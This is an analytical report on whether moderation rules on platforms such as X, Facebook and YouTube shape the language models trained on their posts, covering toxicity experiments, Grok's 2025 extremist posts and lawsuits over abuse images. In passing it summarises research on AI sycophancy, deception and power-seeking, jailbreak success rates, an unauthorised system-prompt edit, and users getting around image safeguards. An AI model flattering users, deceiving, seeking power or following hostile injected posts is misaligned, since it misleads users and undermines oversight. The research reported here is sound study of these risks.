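A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that toxic text produces activations further along it. A model has more concepts than dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

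E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. For example, if toxicity shares most of its direction with politics, pushing a model away from toxic text also disrupts what it writes about politics.

The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 features, each a short repeating sequence, into 4 dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap between two features must be at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. Features for sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added more examples of those sequences, the entanglement of their features fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. Features for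 toxic text may likewise be more entangled when filtering has made such text rare in the corpus.

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of clean web text from C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the corpus. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained each version twice with different seeds. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, a reduction in clean text can't explain the results, but the versions with more 4chan posts were also trained on more tokens overall.

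To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to separate toxic from harmless text using only the activations in one part of a model. They trained one for each of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model whose training data was 25 per cent 4chan posts than in the one trained without any. The average gain was small, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew, and the next step relied on those heads.

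That step was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text, without changing its weights. The team steered the 30 best attention heads at three strengths. It also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The table compares the versions with no 4chan posts to those with 10 per cent. The scores are Perspective's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to 3,000 prompts from each of two sets. ToxiGen includes hostile statements about 13 groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic endings.

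| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10 per cent 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
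| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without further treatment, the 4chan posts raised toxicity by 8 points on one set and 15 on the other. After every treatment, the model trained with 4chan posts was less toxic than the one trained without them. The difference was only about 2 points after fine-tuning, which could be chance, but 11 to 17 points after preference training.

With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the share of 4chan posts in the corpus increased to 10 per cent. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan posts. With fine-tuning and preference training, ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15 per cent, though the margin was less than a point. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

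The table overstates the benefit of strong steering, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, measured as loss (lower is better). Strong steering raised the loss from 2.60 to 2.88 in the model trained without 4chan posts and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with them. A fairer comparison is between treatments that do similar damage. Medium steering left the 4chan model with a loss of 2.85, close to the other model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With gentler steering, it did better on ToxiGen and about equally well on RealToxicityPrompts, with a smaller increase in loss.

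Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding computer-optimised text to make the models comply. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the other. With only 200 requests, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### How far does the 4chan result apply?

The experiment used one small model, trained on about a three-hundredth as much text as Olmo 3. Its versions scored 31 to 33 per cent on a general knowledge test where guessing gives about 25 per cent. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens may already have seen enough abuse to represent it well, in which case adding more abusive text would bring little benefit.

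4chan is also an extreme source, and the smallest amount added was 5 per cent of the corpus. That is far more than the rule changes discussed earlier would add, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small shift would make a model easier to correct. The team also didn't test an equal amount of polite forum text, so some of the benefit might come from seeing more informal conversation of any kind.

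Finally, Perspective alone judged what the models wrote, so politely worded contempt could get a low score.

Two other teams found something similar with larger models. Sam and colleagues' models trained only on safe text were still less safe after post-training than those that had also seen rewritten harmful material and refusals, starting partway through pretraining. The safer models, however, learned from explanations of harm rather than raw abuse.

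The model that Tice and colleagues trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI systems behaved slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training, but better afterwards. The researchers suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that post-training can more easily target behaviour a model has already learned. But they also found that adding such documents only near the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in bad choices. Toxic posts might likewise do more lasting harm if added late in training.

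### What post-training leaves in place

Tice and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a difference in behaviour can survive later training. Training on documents about AI systems behaving well had cut the base model's bad choices by 36 percentage points. The team then gave all its models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained on those documents, so about 70 per cent of the original gap remained.

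Part of the reason may be that the post-training covered other problems. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power. Such post-training would probably reduce slurs more than it would correct a slanted view of a subject its examples never mention. The team also used a fairly simple form of post-training, without the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

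The most precise measurement is of the probability a model assigns to particular documents, not of its behaviour. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The inserted text made up 0.135 per cent of the tokens. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had seen the same text in the same order without the insertions.

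Training once on a new document raised the probability the model gave each of the document's tokens by about 2 per cent on average. Both models then went through the institute's full post-training, including reinforcement learning, and 89 per cent of the average effect remained. Further pretraining erased much more, and documents inserted early in that stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of it. Post-training therefore leaves most traces of recent text in the weights, although a model that gives an abusive post a slightly higher probability may still never write one.

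*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports similar evidence about habits of judgement. It covers 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". The researchers fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own instruction data and the other's. The resulting models' biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping them by base model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither factor explains most of the variation. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so pretraining text may not be the whole cause, although the researchers found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral.

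Other results give post-training a larger role. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares which questions models give way on when a user pushes back, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that share a base but went through different post-training. The base model was the worst predictor of these questions for the finished model, and an earlier stage of the model's own post-training was usually the best. The base mattered more in models that skipped fine-tuning on example answers and went straight to training with rewards.

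*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) may help reconcile these findings. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B already has the internal components for going along with a stated opinion before post-training, and that post-training strengthens some of them. The tendency may therefore come from pretraining, with post-training largely determining when it appears.

Researchers often describe such tendencies as suppressed rather than erased. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training bypassed a model's mechanism for producing toxic text but left it in place. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), further training tends to pull models back towards what they learned in pretraining, and the pull grows with the size of the model and its corpus. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against taking "suppressed" too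 literally, because post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and so can't simply be removed to recover the original model.

### Text that a model never saw

If post-training only suppresses what a model has learned, leaving text out of pretraining might have a more lasting effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about hazardous biology from a corpus and training 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without hurting their performance on unrelated ones.

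The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. One such safeguard wore off quickly even when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this result applies to toxicity, so strict moderation may not have a lasting effect on a model, even though the removed text never reaches the corpus. They also tested models from Maini and colleagues' experiments, and the ones trained on filtered text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the ones trained on unfiltered text. They speculate that the results differ because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be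 insulting. This explanation fits both sets of results.

Closing a forum could therefore leave a lasting gap in what a model knows about that forum's slang, in-jokes or conspiracy theories, if no other source in the corpus covers them. But closing the forum would not reliably stop the model from being abusive. Retrieval could also fill the gap, since the filtered models used the missing information well when it was in the prompt.

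### Can instructions override a model's habits?

A company that dislikes how its model treats some kind of post can also give it new instructions. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested how well this works when models moderate content. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both already post-trained, to decide whether to remove or allow 500 posts without a policy. Then they gave the models either a looser rule, which banned only explicit dehumanisation, or a stricter one, which banned anything offensive.

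For the looser rule, the researchers took the posts a model had first removed and counted how many it now allowed. For the stricter rule, they took the posts it had first allowed and counted how many it now removed. They call the model's failures to change its decision "alignment inertia" and treat them as a sign that earlier training still constrains it.

But the count includes posts on which the model was right to make the same decision under both rules. By the audit's own answer key, harmless posts should stay up and hate speech should come down under both the stricter and the looser rule. Excluding those posts, using the audit's results for each type of post, makes both models appear to follow the rules much more closely.

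| Model and new rule | Decisions changed, all posts counted | Decisions changed, where the rule required it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, looser | 51 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Llama, stricter | 48 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Mistral, looser | 73 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Mistral, stricter | 58 per cent | 93 per cent |

The corrected figures for the stricter rule rest on only 28 posts for Llama and 14 for Mistral. The same problem affects one of the audit's more surprising findings, that fine-tuning Llama on 1,500 examples of the stricter rule made it change fewer decisions, 21 per cent instead of 48. After fine-tuning, Llama left harmless posts up, as the examples had taught it to. Of the 28 posts the rule required it to remove, it removed 22, compared with 24 when it had only the instruction.

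Llama did show some resistance to the new rules. It still removed nearly a third of the posts that the looser rule allowed. In a parallel test on medical claims, a stricter rule led it to remove only 17 per cent of the false claims it had first let through. Some of those failures may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than resistance, if Llama mistook false claims for accepted medicine.

Barreto and colleagues infer the influence of pretraining data from the models' resistance rather than measuring it. They traced some decisions to particular training examples, but only to examples from their own fine-tuning. Both models had already been through post-training, so their moderation habits could come from that stage as easily as from web text, and the team leaves tests on base models to future work. The audit is better evidence that a system prompt is an unreliable way to correct a model than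 that old posts cause the model's resistance.

### Careful and careless developers

Looser rules on a platform could be harmless or even useful to a careful developer. A developer who applies preference training and tests the result may end up with a model that recognises abuse better and produces less of it. They can also clean the text before training. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using a Google model to rewrite messages from 100,000 4chan discussions, with the aim of removing the abuse and keeping any useful facts. But careful developers hardly need a platform to loosen its rules, because they can download 4chan posts, as Li and colleagues did, and choose how many to include.

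If a careless developer does less to correct the base model's behaviour, the extra toxicity in Li and colleagues' untreated models could reach users. Developers who publish a model's weights also lose control over its later training, and its pretraining data can affect how it responds to that training.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed only in the last stretch of their pretraining text. After the same harmless training, the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, but by different amounts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial data to study how fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area leads to bad behaviour in others. As the share of bad answers in the pretraining data rose from 32.5 to 100 per cent, the rate of bad answers in other areas rose from about 7 to 15 per cent on the hardest task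 but hardly changed on the easiest. These pretraining shares are far higher than any platform's rules would produce.

Even careful developers correct only the problems they look for. Toxicity is easy to look for because classifiers and test prompts already exist. A political slant is harder to notice, and the effect of scripted Chinese news on Llama 2 persisted through ordinary post-training in English. Later training also repaired only part of the damage from short, popular Twitter posts. A rule that allows more slurs is therefore less likely to affect a finished chatbot than a rule like Meta's, which allows politely worded hostility.

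## When one company owns the platform and the model

A developer that buys or crawls posts can undo some of the effects of a platform's rules on those posts by filtering them, using fewer of them, or training the finished model to answer differently. If the platform's owner also owns the developer, the company that changed the rules also makes those decisions. X and xAI are the clearest case, though Meta and Google also train models on material from their own platforms.

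### What ownership adds to the four premises

Ownership most affects premise 2, that enough of the text reaches the corpus. An owner has every post without needing a crawler or a licence, can decide what share of the corpus the posts make up, and can refuse the same text to other developers, as X does.

When one company owns both the platform and the model, its moderation rules and training policy can serve a single aim. A platform that only sells its posts has to please users, advertisers and data buyers, but a company that also trains a model can consider how a rule will affect its next model. Social Media Today suggests that Grok's use of X's posts helps explain why X is so keen to remove spam and junk from its feed. This is a commentator's guess, but it shows how training needs could influence moderation.

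Premise 3 is as uncertain as before, because ownership doesn't change what a model learns from a given text. But an owner has records that outsiders lack, such as removed and demoted posts, users' reports, and full counts of likes and views. If it used those counts to train mainly on popular posts, its training data would be more like the sets that weakened Llama's reasoning in Xing and colleagues' experiment. If it used the reports to drop abusive posts, it could build a cleaner corpus than any outsider could.

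Premise 4 becomes more likely if the owner wanted the change. An independent developer that finds a slant in a platform's text has some reason to correct it in post-training, but an owner that loosened the rules because it disliked them may see nothing to correct. In the earlier example, four premises, each with an 80 per cent chance, gave the propagation claim a 41 per cent chance. If ownership makes premise 2 certain and raises premise 4 to 90 per cent, the claim's chance rises to 58 per cent. These numbers are invented, but ownership does raise the chance when the owner has one consistent aim.

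When one company owns both the platform and the model, it is harder to prove that moderation choices slanted the model's answers, because the company could get the same slant by writing its opinions into the system prompt.

### From Twitter to SpaceXSI

Musk controlled both X and xAI well before they merged. He founded xAI in 2023, the year after he bought Twitter, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November. Two months earlier, X had changed its privacy policy to allow training AI models on the information it collects. In November 2024 it added a similar permission to its terms of service, as part of the licence users grant X over their posts. Users can opt out in their settings, and X exempts posts from private accounts.

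A company that has permission to train on posts may not have done so. Common control of X and xAI let the Grok chatbot search X posts live, but X's help page for Grok-1 stated that xAI had not pretrained the model on them.

xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering. SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and SpaceX warns investors in the prospectus that he will be able to decide shareholder votes. He can therefore set both the platform's rules and the model's training policy.

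The AI company's name has since changed twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Musk announced the change to SpaceXSI on 4 October, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Oregon's lawsuit of November 2026 names SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. among the defendants, but the state's attorney general still called the company xAI when announcing the suit.

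### What SpaceX told investors about the posts

SpaceX's prospectus presents X's posts as a competitive advantage for Grok. It describes "proprietary access to a real-time information stream of approximately 350 million daily posts" and says this access makes Grok's answers fresher, more relevant and better informed about different viewpoints.

These passages describe retrieval, not training. SpaceX says it can improve its models so quickly because of its ownership of the training infrastructure, its computing clusters, and its focus on truth and usefulness. It also calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business, which could refer to training, retrieval or both. The figure of 350 million therefore does not measure how much text from X goes into Grok's training.

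SpaceX's count of "daily posts" covers more than what people write. It includes reposts, images and video, as well as what Grok provides to users in real time, and SpaceX warns that some posts may come from AI or AI-managed accounts. In 2023 X reported 500 million posts a day, according to Social Media Today, of which 100 million were original posts, 100 million were replies and the rest were quotes and reposts.

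The figure does allow a rough estimate of how much text X could supply. If original posts and replies still make up two fifths of the total, users write about 140 million of them a day. At 30 tokens each, that is 4.2 billion tokens a day, or about 1.5 trillion a year. A year of these posts and replies would make up about 6 per cent of a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens, the size Reflection used for Beam.

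A two-point rise in the toxic share of X's text would then shift the corpus by about 0.13 points, compared with 0.007 points in the earlier example, where one platform supplied 1 per cent of Beam's English web text. An owner that used all its data could therefore make the effect of its own rule change almost twenty times as large. In practice, it would probably discard spam, duplicates and very short posts, which would lower X's share of the corpus, or include several years of posts, which would raise it. The actual share in xAI's corpus is not public.

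### "Garbage" and "divisive facts"

On 21 June 2025 Musk wrote on X that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". He planned to use a coming version of Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain on the result. The same day he asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were politically incorrect but true.

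These posts show that Musk, who sets X's rules, also wanted to change Grok's training text. They are weak evidence that xAI rewrote a corpus or trained on the replies.

If xAI had carried out the first plan in full, X's moderation rules would have mattered less, because Grok would have learned from posts rewritten by a model. The instructions for rewriting would have influenced Grok more than any rule about what users may post. The rewriting model might also have added its own biases, as may have happened in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, which used a model to rewrite toxic sentences.

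The request for "divisive facts" is closer to a state scripting the news than to moderation. If it brought in 100,000 replies of 50 tokens each, they would make up less than one token in a million of Olmo 3's pretraining text. They could matter far more in a late training stage or in post-training. Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 documents to change Llama 2's answers about China's government, because they trained the model on those documents separately, after its main pretraining.

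### When the model's own posts return

Grok also writes posts. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed in January describes Grok replying publicly to users from the @grok account and, starting in December 2025, altering users' images on request and publishing the results on X. If xAI trains on public posts, Grok can learn from its own output. A looser rule about what Grok may publish would then affect the next model's training data, even if human users wrote nothing new.

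A simple model shows when this would matter. Let h be the toxic share of what people post, g the share of all posts that come from the model, and k the toxicity of the model's posts relative to the text it learned from. If each new model learns only from the platform, the toxic share of the platform's text settles at

t = (1 − g)h / (1 − gk)

Suppose that 4 per cent of human posts are toxic and the model writes a tenth of all posts (g = 0.1). The toxic share of all posts (t) settles at 4.5 per cent if the model's posts are twice as toxic as its training text (k = 2), and at 3.8 per cent if they are half as toxic. Toxicity keeps growing only if gk reaches 1, which here would require the model's posts to be ten times as toxic as its training text. Training on other sources as well would weaken the feedback further. Post-training usually makes a chatbot's text milder than its corpus, so the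 feedback would more likely reduce the share of ordinary insults than increase it.

Images are different, because Grok produced many that X's rules forbid. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that CCDH analysed a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million Grok-generated images. CCDH estimated that users had created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the eleven days to 8 January 2026. Even if all 4.6 million images were posted in those days, one per post, they would have made up only about one in 840 of X's posts. But their share of the images available for training an image generator would be much larger, and Friedrich and colleagues found that each unsafe image had the largest effect when such images were a small share of the data.

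When assembling training data, an owner can easily exclude anything its model posts from a known account, but Grok's text and images are much harder to recognise once users have copied them into their own posts.

### The owner could also filter best

Common ownership could instead weaken the link between a platform's rules and its model. Moderators' decisions are labelled examples of what a developer might want to exclude, and the platform has far more of them than anyone else. In the second half of 2024 alone, X removed or labelled 6.1 million posts for hateful conduct, equal to about a sixth of the number of labelled records behind Perspective. X can also see the conversation around a post and the history of the account that posted it.

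X and xAI also hold records of suspected illegal material, which they can use to keep the files they have reported out of their training data. Citing Oregon's complaint, Silverman reports that the two companies sent 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in January 2026, up from 116,850 in December. The state cites the rise as evidence of poor safeguards.

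An owner might not use this knowledge. An earlier suit alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, doesn't apply standard filters to remove sexual and abusive content from its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. No court has tested that allegation.

Filtering can also drive away a developer's customers. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Stability AI removed sexual content from the training data for version 2 of its image generator. Some users called this censorship, and the version was much less popular than those before and after it. A later version produced more sexual content. A lawyer suing the company argues that it abandoned the restriction for profit, while Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety isn't a priority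 "categorically wrong". Stability AI doesn't own a social platform, but a company that does would face the same temptation to filter less in order to keep customers.

Moderation labels are a flawed basis for filtering training data because they reflect the platform's rules at the time. When X deleted its ban on misgendering, its moderators stopped marking such posts as violations. The rule change would leave more of these posts on the platform, and a filter trained on the moderators' later decisions would also learn to let them into the corpus.

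Suppose a new rule allows 100 hostile posts that the old one banned. An outside developer's filter, built on the developer's own definition of abuse, catches 90 of them. The platform owner's filter catches 95 if it learned from decisions made under the old rule, because it has better examples. If it learned from decisions made under the new rule, it may catch none.

| Filter | Hostile posts left in the corpus |
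|---|---|
| Outside developer's own | 10 |
| Owner's, based on decisions before the change | 5 |
| Owner's, based on decisions after the change | Up to 100 |

The owner can therefore build either the best filter or the worst, depending on whether it wants its model to follow the platform's current rules. A company that loosened its rules on principle might well consider the old labels mistaken.

### The lawsuit of August 2026

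One lawsuit makes an argument much like the propagation claim, but about images. On 26 August 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California. Earlier suits alleged that Grok turned ordinary photographs of children into abusive images. This appears to be the first to allege that xAI also trained Grok on abuse images. Images of Doe's abuse as a small child have circulated online for about twenty years. She wants damages of at least $150,000 per violation and the destruction of any illegal material that xAI holds, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026).

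Much of the training argument rests on xAI's own policy, which makes both public X posts and Grok's output eligible for training, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*. The complaint argues that abusive images Grok posted on X therefore went back into its training. It also argues that removing the posts would not solve the problem, because a trained model can keep an image's influence after the original is gone. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports the complaint's explanation that removing one example's influence from a trained model is technically difficult.

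A company with permission to train on every public post may still use only some of them, or filter out illegal images first. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* relays the inference that Grok's model probably was trained on any abuse material posted on X over the past year. The terms of service alone can't support that inference. Gizmodo quotes a more cautious passage from the complaint, which begins "If such material entered training".

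Elsewhere the plaintiff's side alleges outright that xAI used her images, and cites hashes, the digital fingerprints of files that child protection groups use to recognise known abuse images when they reappear. According to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, her lawyers say that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used hashes to identify AI-generated images of her on X.

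If correct, this is strong evidence that the generated images depict a real victim, which is usually hard to prove. It is much weaker evidence that Grok was trained on images of her. Somebody could have given Grok an old image of her to alter, and the suit itself alleges that xAI designed Grok to alter real photographs. To find out, an expert would have to compare the files xAI used for training with the hashes of her known images. None of these reports describes such a comparison, but the court could order xAI to allow one if the case goes ahead.

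If abuse images did enter the training data, X's speed in removing posts may have made little difference. Oregon's justice department says that nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's study were still public a week or more after CCDH identified them. That delay would give an outside crawler more time to copy the images, but xAI could have copied every one at publication. In that case, removing an image from X would keep it out of later training only if xAI's copy was removed too. Tumblr's faulty export, which picked up posts from suspended blogs, shows that a company can't assume its removals carry over to training data.

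xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, and neither xAI nor SpaceX answered the Irish Examiner's source, the Guardian. The nearest thing to a reply came on 23 November, when Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's images. A spokesperson told Silverman that sexual content involving minors "has no place on X or in Grok". According to the statement, the people who made such images had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked around the safeguards, which the company tightened promptly. It now screens every prompt before Grok generates an image and every image afterwards. These measures concern what users can get out of Grok, and the quoted statement doesn't address what xAI trained it on.

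### Meta and Google

Meta at first kept its users' posts out of its open models. According to its paper on Llama 2 (2023), the training corpus contained no data from Meta's products or services, and according to its model card for Llama 3 (2024), that model's training data included no Meta user data. But in September 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the company had used public Facebook and Instagram posts to train its new AI assistant.

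Meta ended the exclusion with Llama 4, released in April 2025. The model card lists "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook" among the training data, along with people's interactions with the Meta AI assistant. For the first time, Meta's moderation could affect one of its open language models through posts Meta supplied itself.

Meta's best-known rule change, its January 2025 rewrite of its hate speech definition, could not have affected Llama 4's pretraining data, which ends in August 2024. Any hostile posts that the new definition allowed could reach only later stages of training or later models. Comparing Llama 3 with Llama 4 would not isolate the effect of Facebook's and Instagram's text, because Meta also changed the models' design and much of their other data.

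The model card doesn't give the share of training data that came from posts either. Meta reports about 40 trillion training tokens for one version of Llama 4 and 22 trillion for another. If posts made up 5 per cent of the smaller total, they would amount to 1.1 trillion tokens, but the model card is also consistent with a much smaller or larger share.

Google owns YouTube and confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains its Gemini models and its video generator Veo 3 on some of YouTube's videos. The useful text for a language model is mostly transcribed speech from the videos. YouTube's rules on what people may say in a video could therefore influence Gemini much as rules on posts could influence Grok. Google also buys Reddit's posts, so a change in YouTube's rules would affect only one of its large sources of conversation.

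### What European regulators have restricted

European data-protection law limits how a company can use posts from its own platform. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises both X and Meta, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts without adequate safeguards. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year, and made the commitment permanent in September.

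The commitment covers less than three months of processing. In April 2025 the commission opened a wider inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It opened another in February 2026 over Grok's sexualised images. SpaceX cited that inquiry as an example when warning investors that it could lose access to some markets because of regulatory action, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

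Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' posts in June 2024, after a request from the same commission. It resumed them in May 2025 with a form for users who object, and limited the training to adults' public posts and people's conversations with its AI. A German consumer group asked a Cologne court to stop the training, but the court refused four days before it was due to start.

These cases concern privacy and users' right to object, rather than which opinions or insults a company allows, but they can still change how moderation affects a model. The pause suggests that the Facebook and Instagram posts in Llama 4's training data came mostly from people outside the European Union, so Meta's rules for American users probably influenced that text more than its rules for Europeans did. An opt-out has a similar but smaller effect, because the users who object may differ in their politics or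 manners from those who don't.

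## Did posts on X cause Grok's failures?

Twice in 2025, Grok posted extremist claims from its public account on X. In May it wrote about a supposed genocide of white South Africans, and in July it praised Hitler. The evidence on both episodes points first to changes in the software and instructions around the model. Some commentators instead blamed the posts that X had allowed since Musk bought it. If a platform's moderation choices do affect models trained on its data, that ought to be easiest to confirm here, because one company owns both X and Grok.

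### "White genocide" in May

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X*, mention that it did this even when users asked about healthcare and sport. The behaviour lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI explained the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement that Gizmodo quotes. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes,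 xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

xAI did not name the person responsible, and outsiders could not check its account. Still, the account fits what users saw. A model trained on too many posts about South Africa might give slanted answers about that country, but it would have little reason to bring it up in a conversation about sport. Nor would the habit appear overnight and vanish the same day.

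That week, Grok also questioned the established death toll of the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was responsible.

### Praise for Hitler in July

A few days before 8 July, Musk promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers. xAI had also recently added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that media sources were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

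Grok's output on 8 July included praise for Hitler, a call for a second Holocaust and a claim that Ashkenazi surnames were a sign of radical leftists who hate white people. It also referred to Grok as "MechaHitler", after a character in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. That evening xAI froze Grok's X account, but users could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

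Four explanations followed in four days.

| Date | Source | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 6 p.m. Eastern | Grok's replies | An error by an "earlier model iteration" |
| 8 July, about 7 p.m. | Statement on Grok's account | xAI was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted, and users helped it find where training could improve |
| 9 July | Musk | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate |
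| 11 July | xAI's apology | A faulty update to code that ran before the model |

PolitiFact gives the times of the first two. The first deserves little weight, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its own updates.

xAI's apology gives the most detailed explanation. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI said that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours. If the fault ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time, when Grok began to disown its posts, it started at about 2 a.m.

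xAI also published the instructions it blamed. One told Grok to "tell it like it is", and others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to write an engaging reply, as a human would. In a thread full of hatred of Jews, a model that followed those instructions would write more of it.

### What each cause predicts

At least five things could have caused the July posts, and each would leave a different pattern.

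| Possible cause | How it would start | How long it would last | Would it appear away from X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hateful pretraining data | With a new base model | Until the company retrains or replaces the model | Yes |
| A change in post-training | With a new version of the model | Until the company retrains the model or restores the old version | Yes |
| A new system prompt | At once | Until somebody edits the prompt | Only in products that use the prompt |
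| Hostile posts fed in from the thread | At once, when the code changes | Until somebody fixes the code | No |
| Baiting by users | Whenever users try it | Until the company blocks the trick | Yes, if users try it there |

The sudden start is evidence against pretraining data as the trigger, and the training dates strengthen that evidence. According to the California disclosure at the end of a safety document by xAI (2025), Grok 3 and Grok 4 both began training in about September 2024. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, the day after the antisemitic posts. The account was therefore probably running a version of Grok 3. That model's original pretraining must have ended before its February release, so it could not have included anything X users wrote that summer.

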